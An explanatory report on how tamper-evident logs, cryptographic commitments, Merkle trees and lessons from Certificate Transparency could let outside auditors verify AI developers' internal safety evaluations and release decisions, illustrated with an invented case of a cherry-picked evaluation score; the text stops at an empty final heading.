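# Tamper-evident logs and cryptographic attestation for AI developers' internal safety processes

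## What an outsider would have to check, and the basic tools for checking it

Tamper-evident logs and cryptographic attestation let people check records without trusting whoever keeps them. A log is tamper-evident if nobody can alter or remove an entry without others being able to detect it. An attestation is a signed statement of fact, for instance that a particular program ran on a particular computer. Web browsers already use such logs to help catch wrongly issued website certificates. Researchers now propose similar methods for the companies that build the most capable AI models, because almost nobody outside those companies can confirm their claims about safety.

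### From checkpoint to release

An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Once a checkpoint looks good enough to release, staff test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems.

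*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute, gives one public description of such testing. To test hacking, the institute hides a piece of text, the "flag", in a target computer system and sets the model to find it. The model works inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, feeds it prompts and helps it recover from errors. If the model finds the flag, a program can count the success automatically. Open-ended questions need more judgement, so a second language model marks the answers against a rubric written by experts, and the institute calibrates that marker against human scores. An evaluation run is one execution of a test on one model with one set-up, and it produces transcripts and a score.

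Next the developer compares the score with a threshold. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a document that sets out in advance which findings require which precautions. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its model Astra had crossed such a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, that finding required stronger safeguards.

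A person or committee then approves the release, refuses it or attaches conditions. There may be several such decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, use inside the company and public release as separate stages with their own controls. OpenAI also called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* from September.

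### Who would check, and what a published report leaves out

A regulator wants to know whether a developer followed its own framework, because existing law mostly requires companies to have some safety policy and lets them decide its content. A rival wants to know that the developer is taking precautions too. A customer such as a hospital wants to know that the model it is buying is the one that passed the tests. An auditor works on behalf of people like these and must be able to defend its conclusions to them. All of them need to know which weights the staff tested, how many runs there were, which version of the threshold applied at the time, and who approved the release.

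Outsiders usually get a report that the developer wrote. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and rarely shows whether the result carries over to other settings or whether someone softened or withheld bad findings. Longer reports would not fix this, because weights and training methods are trade secrets, details of biological threats could help an attacker, and test questions lose their value once a developer can train on them. The staff who judge whether a model is safe also work for a company that wants to sell it quickly.

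Outsiders may be unable to verify even simple facts about a company's process. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), and readers had no way to tell which account was right. In the same week, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra had come close to the critical hacking threshold. Revising a framework after experience may be quite sensible, but a checker then has to establish which text was in force when the company made its decision.

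### Verifiable claims and levels of audit

By April 2019, many AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders could not tell whether they followed them. A workshop that month led to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which proposed building tools for this problem. It recommended that developers make verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood one can assess by evidence and argument. For example, "This model solved 17 of these 100 tasks on 3 March" is a verifiable claim, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be one.

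"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) made ten recommendations covering institutions, software and hardware. One was that standards bodies should work out requirements for audit trails, which are traceable logs of the steps in designing, testing and running a system, similar to the flight data recorder of a commercial aircraft. No such standards existed for AI at the time. The paper noted that designers would have to trade off completeness and tamperproofing, among other things, against efficiency, and that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

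*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage also led, is mainly about the people who would do the checking. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would examine the company as a whole, because a finding that is correct for one model may not hold for the others. A developer may keep dozens of checkpoints and variants, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved one. The same weights can also behave differently when the instructions, filters or tools around them change.

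No audit gives certainty, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that differ in how much the auditor must take on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor can detect | What can escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
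| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs throughout, attested hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

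Rough estimates put the cost of an audit at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for higher levels. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at that point and AAL-4 was infeasible.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that the company began on-site assessments in November 2026 with outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that this pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit.

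The higher levels are so hard because they require completeness, meaning that a record contains everything it should. An auditor can study every document a company hands over and still not know that it withheld one. Switching off a safety feature takes only a moment, and an employee can carry model weights out of a building on a USB stick, so either could go unrecorded. Brundage and colleagues suggest whistleblower bounties and technical measures such as compute accounting, which tracks what a company's computers have been doing.

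Tamper-evident logging across a developer's whole infrastructure is at AAL-4 on their scale. The elements of such a log are much simpler, and any developer could start using them now on its existing computers.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The widely used SHA-256 always gives 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, but even the smallest change gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. So someone who has kept the hash of a test transcript can later hash the transcript again to check whether it has changed.

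A commitment is a published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Suppose a developer wants to fix a score today and disclose it in a year. Publishing the bare hash of "23%" would give the score away, because anyone could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and look for the match. The developer therefore hashes the score together with a long random number and publishes the result. A year later it discloses both the score and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Until then, the published value gives no useful clue to the score. The developer also cannot open the commitment as "17%", because it would need a second input with the same hash. The guarantee does not cover scores that the developer never committed to.

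A digital signature is made with a secret key that has a matching public key. The signer's computer combines the message with the secret key to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this message. If a head of safety signs "I approve checkpoint 41" and someone changes 41 to 42, the check fails. A valid signature does not show that the statement is true.

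For AI models, the most useful hash is the weight hash, which is computed from the files that contain the weights. It is 64 characters long even for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Including it in a test record identifies exactly which weights were tested, whereas a product name might cover a dozen versions. If the weight hash in the approval differs from the one in the test record, the company has tested one set of weights and approved another.

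Outsiders cannot compute a weight hash because they do not have the weights, and a customer using a model over the internet cannot tell which weights produced an answer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a research meeting in May, describes proof of which model version is running as commercially useful and apparently achievable with current methods. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs to tie them to specific weights.

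The weight hash is also a poor guide to behaviour. Converting the weights to a less precise number format changes the hash completely, though the model may act almost as before. Changing the tools or filters can greatly alter what the model does without changing the hash. A record meant to explain a score therefore also needs a hash of the set-up.

### The 23% run and the 17% run

In this invented example, a developer records 2,000 evaluation runs in a quarter. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards if a model scores above 20% on a certain hacking test. One run of the checkpoint the developer intends to release scores 23%. A later run on the same weights with a weaker set-up scores 17%. The approval cites the 17%, and the developer releases the model without the stronger safeguards.

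Both scores can be genuine. The AI Security Institute says that prompt wording, extra training on similar tasks, and the tools in the scaffold, among other things, can raise or lower a result. A hacking test is meant to measure what a determined attacker could get from the model, so the stronger set-up would normally count. But the developer may have had an honest reason to set the 23% aside. The institute warns that scores come out too high when testers tune a set-up on the tasks used in the test. If that happened here, the later run could be the better measurement.

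Chance also affects the score. Suppose the test has 100 independent tasks and the model has a 20% probability of solving each. The standard deviation of the score is then √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points, so the same model with the same set-up could easily score 17% or 23%. A developer that runs the test twice and reports the lower score will report a little under 18% on average, and one that reports the lowest of ten runs will report about 14%. An outsider who does not know how many runs there were can learn little from a single published score.

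Now suppose that this developer hashes every transcript, and that its head of safety signs an approval containing the weight hash and the score of 17%. Every check succeeds, because the transcript is unaltered, the signature is valid, and the weight hash matches the released model. An auditor who repeats the cited run with its recorded set-up will get a score close to 17%. At AAL-2 the auditor would also look through samples of the test logs and might find the 23% run, if it is in the logs and in the sample. The following sections cover whether each mechanism would bring the 23% run to an outsider's notice, and what the developer could do to prevent that.

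## Append-only logs built from hashes

The developer in the example hashed each of its 2,000 transcripts separately, which exposes later edits to any of them. But if an employee deletes both the 23% transcript and its hash, the other 1,999 still match their hashes and nothing shows that one is missing. An append-only log computes later hashes partly from earlier entries, so removing an entry changes the hashes that follow it.

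### What tamper-evident means

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) defines tamper evidence for a log whose operator is its only author and may be dishonest. Each time the operator adds an entry, it signs and publishes a commitment that fixes every entry so far. Outsiders can then demand two kinds of proof. A membership proof shows that a certain entry is at a certain position under a certain commitment, and an incremental proof shows that a later commitment covers everything an earlier one covered, unchanged. Later standards call these inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. The log is tamper-evident if, for any two commitments that pass the incremental check, the operator cannot prove one version of an entry under the first and a different version under the second.

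Under this definition, the operator can still wipe the disk. Crosby and Wallach thought it impractical to prevent that while the operator holds the records, and aimed only to make it detectable. *Tamper resistant*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes a process that makes alterations difficult, costly or both. "Tamper-proof" would mean that nobody can alter the record, which is more an aspiration than a property of real systems.

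Access control determines which accounts can write or delete records. It stops ordinary staff from changing records without permission, but the company sets the rules, and an administrator can loosen them, delete a record and restore them without an outsider noticing.

Write-once storage is stronger. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells storage with a "compliance mode" in which no user, including the account's owner, can overwrite or delete a protected file. The only way to remove such a file early is to delete the whole AWS account, according to a reply on the AWS support forum (*delete s3 bucket where retention mode is set to compliance mode*). This protects well against a rogue employee, but as Crosby and Wallach point out, an auditor elsewhere cannot independently check that the storage behaves as promised. Nor does it stop a company from copying 1,999 of its 2,000 files into a new store and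 showing the auditor only the new store. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, where the company does not have to convince outsiders.

### Hash chains

A scientist who wanted to prove the date of an idea used to write it in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and leave none blank. Tearing out a page left a trace. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted the same for computer files, which anyone can change without leaving a mark. They linked the records by hashes. In the simplest form of such a chain, the hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

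Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the new entry, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ means joining the two end to end.

The table shows the effect using a toy hash that can be worked out by hand. Each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the new score, and dividing by 97. The table covers five test runs, starting from a hash of zero, first with the original scores and then after someone has changed the third score from 23 to 17.

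| Run | True score | Hash | Score after tampering | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 64 | 14 | 64 |
| 3 | 23 | 67 | 17 | 61 |
| 4 | 9 | 49 | 9 | 57 |
| 5 | 12 | 76 | 12 | 33 |

Every hash from the third onwards is different, so a person who wrote down only the final hash, 76, can tell that something has changed. But a forger can easily cheat this toy version by also changing the fourth score from 9 to 1, which returns the fourth hash to 49 and the fifth to 76. With SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find an entry that compensates like this.

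In Haber and Stornetta's 1991 scheme, a client sends the hash of a document to a timestamping service. The service returns a signed certificate containing a sequence number, the time, the client's number, the document's hash and some data from the previous certificate. It later tells the client who made the next request. Anyone who doubts the date can ask that next client for its certificate, which must contain the first document's hash, and can continue along the chain for as long as they like. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert its hash into certificates that other clients already hold. To post-date one, it would need data from requests that have not arrived yet. The only way to cheat that Haber and Stornetta could find was for the service to prepare a false chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

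The scheme therefore relies on many unrelated clients keeping their certificates, but an AI developer's evaluation log has no such clients, because one company writes all 2,000 entries.

Haber and Stornetta also suggested that a company could hash every document it produces in a day, list the hashes, and timestamp the list. By the time the company learned which documents were incriminating, it would be too late to alter or destroy them unnoticed. They called such documents "tamper-unpredictable". Evaluation runs fit this description only partly, because the staff know that 23% is an unwelcome score as soon as the run ends. The log would therefore need an entry from when the run started.

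### A Merkle tree over eight runs

Proofs in a hash chain are long. To show that entry 3 belongs to a chain with a known final hash, the operator must supply data for every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until a single hash remains. In this diagram, h3 is the hash of entry 3, and h1-4 is the hash that covers entries 1 to 4.

```
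                        h1-8
                /                  \
           h1-4                      h5-8
          /    \                    /    \
      h1-2      h3-4            h5-6      h7-8
      /  \      /  \            /  \      /  \
    h1    h2  h3    h4        h5    h6  h7    h8
```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out the exact rules for public logs of website certificates. The hash of an entry is SHA-256 (or another approved function) applied to a zero byte followed by the entry. The hash of a pair is the same function applied to a byte with the value one, followed by the left hash and the right hash. Because the first bytes differ, nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the number in the left branch is the largest power of two below the total, and the right branch holds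 the rest.

The operator signs the top hash together with the number of entries. The signed result is the tree head.

Suppose an auditor has the tree head and wants to know whether entry 3, the 23% run, is in the log. The operator sends entry 3 and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The auditor then does the following:

1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h3-4.
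3. Hash h1-2 with h3-4 to get h1-4.
4. Hash h1-4 with h5-8 to get h1-8, and compare it with the tree head.

If the hashes match, entry 3 is in the log at that position. The auditor can confirm this without seeing the other seven entries. A false entry 3 would fail the check, because to pass it the operator would have to find a second input with the same hash.

A consistency proof compares two tree heads. Suppose the auditor kept the head for six entries, which is the hash of h1-4 and h5-6, and now receives the head for eight. The operator sends h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. The auditor hashes h1-4 with h5-6 and checks the result against the old head. The auditor then hashes h5-6 with h7-8, hashes h1-4 with that result, and checks the final hash against the new head. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both trees, because both calculations used the same h1-4 and h5-6. If the developer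 had removed entry 3 in between, h1-4 would have changed, and no set of hashes would fit both heads.

### From eight entries to 80 million

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. In a log of 2,000 entries, an inclusion proof needs 11 hashes of 32 bytes, or 352 bytes, and a consistency proof needs at most 12 hashes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a log of this kind for AI agents on personal computers and measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries.

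For a quarter's evaluation runs, a plain hash chain would work almost as well as a tree. A proof would average about 1,000 hashes, or 32 kilobytes, and the complete list of 2,000 hashes is 64 kilobytes, so an auditor could keep all of it. The tree becomes worthwhile when a developer logs every action an agent takes, or when several auditors each want to check a small part of the log.

Crosby and Wallach measured the difference on a log of 80 million messages, which they made by replaying four million system messages from thirteen of their department's servers twenty times. A proof for a randomly chosen message averaged 3,100 bytes. With a hash chain, the operator would have had to send 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. They cared about proof size because logs must be checked often. If the operator knows that nobody will ever check a certain commitment, it can tamper with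 the entries under it without being caught. So every commitment needs some chance of an audit, and people will audit often only if each check requires few resources.

### Keeping the records confidential

A developer can keep sensitive records, such as transcripts about biological weapons, on its own machines and put only a commitment to each one in the log that outsiders read. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide to designing such logs, recommends this for data that is very large or unsuitable for public access. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each record under its own key. A developer can then give an auditor the keys to three records out of a thousand, and the auditor can read those three and check them against the log but cannot open the others. The log still shows some facts unencrypted, such as timestamps and the names of tools.

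The commitment has to include a random number, as with the committed score earlier. Without one, someone could work out the entry by hashing every possibility, even if it contains a checkpoint number, a date, a test name and a whole-number score. With 200 checkpoints, 90 days, 50 tests and 101 possible scores, there are about 91 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can hash in minutes.

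Inclusion proofs create a risk that is easy to overlook, because they contain hashes of other entries. The proof for entry 3 includes h4, so an auditor allowed to see only entry 3 also receives the hash of entry 4. Without a random number in entry 4, the auditor could guess its contents and check each guess against h4. Each entry needs a fresh random number, since a shared one would become known once the developer opened any entry. The developer must also keep these numbers safe, because it cannot open an entry without them.

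Commitments help with deletion too. According to Google, nobody can remove data from such a log without destroying the log or leaving a visible replacement. If the log holds only commitments, the developer can erase a record that contains personal data and leave the log intact. However, the developer can then never open that entry again, and an auditor cannot tell whether the record was erased lawfully or to hide something. Haber and Stornetta held that a person who cannot produce the document behind a hash loses the claim. An auditor could likewise treat a run that the developer cannot open as a failed check.

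A tree head also shows how many entries the log has, so a developer that published one after every run would show its rivals how fast it was testing. Publishing weekly hides the daily pace but gives the developer longer to make changes unnoticed.

### Deleting the 23% run

Suppose the developer logs all 2,000 runs in a Merkle tree and sends the tree head to an auditor every Friday. The 23% run is entry 1,412, and the following Friday's head covers 1,500 entries. The 17% run is entry 1,655. After the release, someone deletes entry 1,412, moves the later entries up by one and rebuilds the tree. This requires 3,997 hash calculations, which take a fraction of a second. The new head has a valid signature, and every remaining entry has a valid inclusion proof.

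Then the auditor asks for a consistency proof from the 1,500-entry head to the new one, and the developer cannot produce it. The developer signed the old head, and Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* describes this as making misbehaviour undeniable. The auditor knows that something in the first 1,500 entries has changed, but not what. The previous Friday's head would narrow the change down to a week's entries. An auditor who had kept the full list of hashes could point to entry 1,412, though the transcript would still be gone.

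A failed proof does not show intent either. If a company restored its log from an old backup and continued from there, the proof would fail in the same way, so the auditor would have to ask for an explanation and judge it.

Detecting a rebuilt log requires somebody outside the developer's control to have kept the old head, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the log with. Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing", and they assume at least one auditor whom the operator cannot corrupt. The security of Haber and Stornetta's scheme in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* depends on the "reliable availability of certain hash values" as well as on the hash function. Zhang acknowledges that when the software runs entirely on one machine, it does not defend against a person with full control of the computer, who can stop the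 program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree.

A head is easy to keep because it is only a hash, a number and a signature. It reveals nothing about the entries if they contain random numbers. Surety, a commercial timestamping service influenced by Haber and Stornetta's work, printed its latest hash in a newspaper once a week. A developer could send its heads to a regulator, an auditor or a rival. When a head is sent matters more than who receives it. If the 23% run finishes on a Tuesday and the next head leaves the company on Friday, the developer has three days to remove the entry without trace. Outsiders also need to know that they all received the same head, which is the job of witnesses.

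Saved heads do not help if a run was never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, which protects only the events it receives.

### Searching the log for high scores

A developer might decide that deleting entry 1,412 is too risky and leave it in the log. An outsider would then see 2,000 commitments that all look alike and have no reason to ask for that one. Crosby and Wallach proposed an extension, Merkle aggregation, that could let the outsider find it.

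Each entry has a label, here its score. Each pair in the tree is labeled with the higher of the two scores below it. These labels go into the hashes, so changing one changes the tree head. For example, if eight runs of the hacking test score 11%, 14%, 23%, 9%, 12%, 17%, 16% and 10%, the pairs are labeled 14%, 23%, 17% and 16%, the two halves 23% and 17%, and the top 23%. When an auditor asks for all runs above 20%, the operator can leave the right half closed because its maximum is 17%, and runs 1 and 2 closed because their maximum is 14%. The operator has to open the second pair, runs 3 and 4, which reveals run 3's score of 23%. The auditor can be sure the answer is complete because every closed part of the tree has a maximum below 20%.

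In the example, this is the most useful property of any log described so far, because the approval cited 17% and a single search would find a higher score on the same test. But the developer attaches the labels, and a 23% run labeled 13 stays hidden until someone opens it and compares the label with the transcript. The labels on closed branches also reveal something about the scores. A yes-or-no label for "above the threshold" reveals less, but it is useless if the company later moves the threshold, and the log's designer has to choose the kind of label at the start. The tree that Laurie and colleagues specify for certificates has no labels, so a developer would have to add them to the standard software.

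### What a log costs and what software exists

The calculations take little processor time. On one core of an ordinary processor of the time, Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 entries a second and signed a new commitment after each. Signing took 83% of the processor time, and moving it elsewhere raised the rate to 10,500 entries a second. The servers they had recorded produced about ten messages a second. When entries were scattered across a log too large for the computer's memory, the prototype retrieved only 32 proofs a second, but a sample of 200 entries would still take about six seconds.

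The hash tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, nearly as much as the 14.0 gigabytes of messages, because the messages were only about 175 bytes each. Evaluation transcripts are far longer, so the tree would be much smaller relative to the data it covers.

Recent systems for AI agents have similar overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. If each of the 2,000 runs in the example had 500 logged actions, the quarter's logging would add 48 seconds of computing and about half a gigabyte of storage. Zhang's software, which also checks permissions before each action, has a median delay of just under 1.3 milliseconds per action and handles about 400 actions a second. Hashing the weights takes longest, at 33 minutes for two terabytes at one gigabyte a second, but is done only once per checkpoint.

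Records that must last for decades need upkeep because hash functions can be broken. Crosby and Wallach used the hash function SHA-1, and researchers have since found different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Haber and Stornetta foresaw that breaking a hash function would cast doubt on every earlier timestamp. They proposed timestamping the old certificates again with a new function before the old one fails.

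General-purpose software for such logs is mature. Google's Trillian extends the certificate log design to any kind of data, and the Go programming language's tools include a library for inclusion and consistency proofs. A newer design stores the tree as static files, and according to transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs*, these logs are easier and cheaper to run than Trillian.

Software made for AI work is further behind. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, reviewed the documentation of eleven popular tools for recording what AI agents do and found no cryptographic protection against later changes to the stored records in any of them. The nearest equivalent from a large cloud provider was AWS CloudTrail, which signs hashes of its log files, but those files list calls to Amazon's services and leave out what a model read and wrote. His own system rejected all three kinds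 of tampering he tried. He describes it as experimental, and no independent party has yet checked its records.

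## Certificate Transparency, the public log system for website certificates

The developer in the example can delete its 23% run without being detected if no outsider has kept an old tree head. It can also leave the run in the log unnoticed if no outsider knows to ask for it. Website certificates used to have a similar problem, because nobody had a full list of them. Certificate Transparency, which dates from 2013, created public lists and gave people reasons to read them.

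### The DigiNotar break-in

When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to that domain name. Organisations called certificate authorities sign these statements and are supposed to check first that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted authorities. Any authority on the list can vouch for any website, so one careless or hacked authority endangers every site.

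In June 2011 someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. The intruder issued 531 false certificates for 344 domain names, and the attack went unnoticed for more than a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. One certificate covered all of Google's subdomains. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found in *Analysis of ‘Operation Black Tulip’* that eavesdroppers used the false certificates against people in Iran for two months. The public learned of the Google certificate on 29 August. DigiNotar revoked it that evening and was bankrupt within a month.

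SecurityWeek reported that the intruder had also altered DigiNotar's own log files to hide traces of the attack. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, could not rule out more undiscovered false certificates. Google could not have looked for them, because there was no public record of the certificates that authorities had issued in its name.

### How a certificate gets into a log

The original design comes from Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*. It works as follows:

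1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a log a "precertificate", a signed draft containing a deliberate flaw that makes browsers reject it. Signing a false draft counts as issuing a false certificate.
2. The log's server checks that the draft comes from a recognised authority, which keeps out spam and shows who is responsible. It immediately returns a signed and dated promise to add the entry within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay, which is usually 24 hours.
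3. The authority puts the promise into the finished certificate, and the website shows the certificate to each visiting browser.
4. The browser checks the signature on the promise and rejects a certificate that has none.
5. The log's operator adds the new entries to a Merkle tree and signs a new tree head.
6. Monitors download every new entry, check that the entries match the tree head, and search for the domain names they care about. An owner who finds an unfamiliar certificate can ask the authority to revoke it.

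A log's signed promise to add a certificate within 24 hours lets authorities issue certificates immediately. However, an attacker can use a false certificate for up to 24 hours before any monitor can see it. An operator that breaks its promise leaves evidence, because anyone holding the signed promise can ask for an inclusion proof after the deadline. The system doesn't check whether certificates are legitimate, so detecting false ones depends on the domain owners.

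Version 2.0, published in 2021, revised the formats and let websites send inclusion proofs along with the promises. In that version, Laurie and colleagues also warned that a dishonest operator could show different versions of a log to different people, so users still have to trust each log. Chrome's current rules, in Google's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, refer to the 2013 design and a newer variant of it.

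### When browsers began to reject unlogged certificates

Google tightened Chrome's rules in stages. Most of the dates below come from Google's *Certificate Transparency*.

| Start date | Certificates that authorities must log | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2015 | "Extended Validation" certificates, for which the authority also checks the organisation's identity | Chrome treats the certificate as an ordinary one, without a warning |
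| 1 June 2016 | All new certificates from Symantec | Chrome rejects the certificate |
| After 30 April 2018 | All new certificates from publicly trusted authorities | Chrome blocks the page and shows a full-page warning |
| 15 June 2026 | Every TLS certificate (the type that websites use) from a publicly trusted authority, even if no browser needs to accept it | The authority breaks Chrome's conditions for trusting it |

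Apple's software began to reject unlogged certificates in October 2018, and Firefox on desktop computers followed in early 2025.

Until the 2026 rule, which Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* describes, a customer could ask an authority to leave a certificate out of the logs if no ordinary browser would need to accept it. Customers who want secrecy can still use a private authority that browsers do not trust, as DigiCert advises.

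Browsers also reject certificates when the authority made an honest mistake. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (agwa.name, 2025) reports that in one week in late 2025, 16 authorities sent certificates to the wrong logs or otherwise mishandled a changeover, and some or all of the main browsers rejected those certificates.

### The Symantec certificates

On 14 September 2015, Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, signed a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it through the logs, as Somogyi and Eijdenberg reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015). The precertificate came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day.

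Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google then found several more using only the logs "and a few minutes of work". After a second audit, Symantec disclosed another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google responded with the June 2016 rule in the table.

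In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the public logs and found about 270 suspicious certificates containing the words "test" or "example". Of these, 127 came from CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec allowed to issue certificates under its name. According to *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017), Symantec's software had flagged the certificates, but CrossCert's managers overrode the flags. CrossCert had passed an outside audit covering July 2015 to June 2016, but all 127 certificates dated from well before or just after that period. To save money, CrossCert had also narrowed what the auditors would sample, and the audit report did not mention this. Ayer's search was not limited to an audit period or a sample, but it could only find certificates that someone had submitted to a log.

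By March 2017, Google estimated that at least 30,000 Symantec certificates had been wrongly issued. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists 127 confirmed cases at CrossCert, one of Symantec's partners. Google probably counted certificates whose checks were unreliable, since Symantec's partners had issued about 30,000 that needed review.

In early 2015, Symantec had issued over 30% of all valid certificates, so rejecting them all at once would have broken a large part of the web. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set a gradual timetable, with Chrome rejecting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 starting in April 2018, and nearly all the others starting in October 2018. Mozilla planned similar steps for Firefox, and Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert.

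### Eighteen months in public view

Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. From February 2024 to August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission, apparently for internal tests. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them. On 1 September 2025 someone raised the matter on the forum Hacker News. Cloudflare's staff mishandled two direct reports before a message to a public mailing list reached the right team on 3 September. Fina had revoked all the certificates by the next morning.

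Cloudflare operates logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company admits to three failures in monitoring certificates issued in its own name. Its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, its filters were too weak for staff to keep up with the many legitimate certificates, and it had not turned on alerts for every domain because of this noise.

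Cloudflare also called the discovery "a lucky one". Most software that looks up addresses does not check whether a certificate is in a log. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did. Fina could therefore have left these certificates unlogged, and they would still have worked in some software. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

### Logs that failed

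In 2021 a single flipped bit gave one entry in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log the wrong hash. DigiCert had already signed tree heads that included that hash, and nobody can construct an entry to match it, so DigiCert could not repair the log and stopped adding to it. Everyone could see that the log was broken, and the cause was almost certainly an accident.

Several important logs have missed their 24-hour deadline (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Chrome's engineers monitor logs in near real time and require 99% availability (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). If necessary, Google retires a log. For example, Chrome stopped accepting new promises from DigiCert's Yeti 2025 log on 24 July 2025 (Google, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*). Older certificates still worked if they also had a promise from a log that Google had not retired. Browsers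 typically require promises from two logs, partly so that one log's failure does not take websites offline.

Logs have also closed because of cost. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, was spending nearly a million dollars a year on its original logs, and each six-month section needed 7 to 10 terabytes of storage. It planned to shut them down in February 2026 and use the cheaper design based on static files instead. The new logs add an entry before returning the promise, so they cannot exceed the maximum merge delay.

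### Would the same conditions hold for AI safety records?

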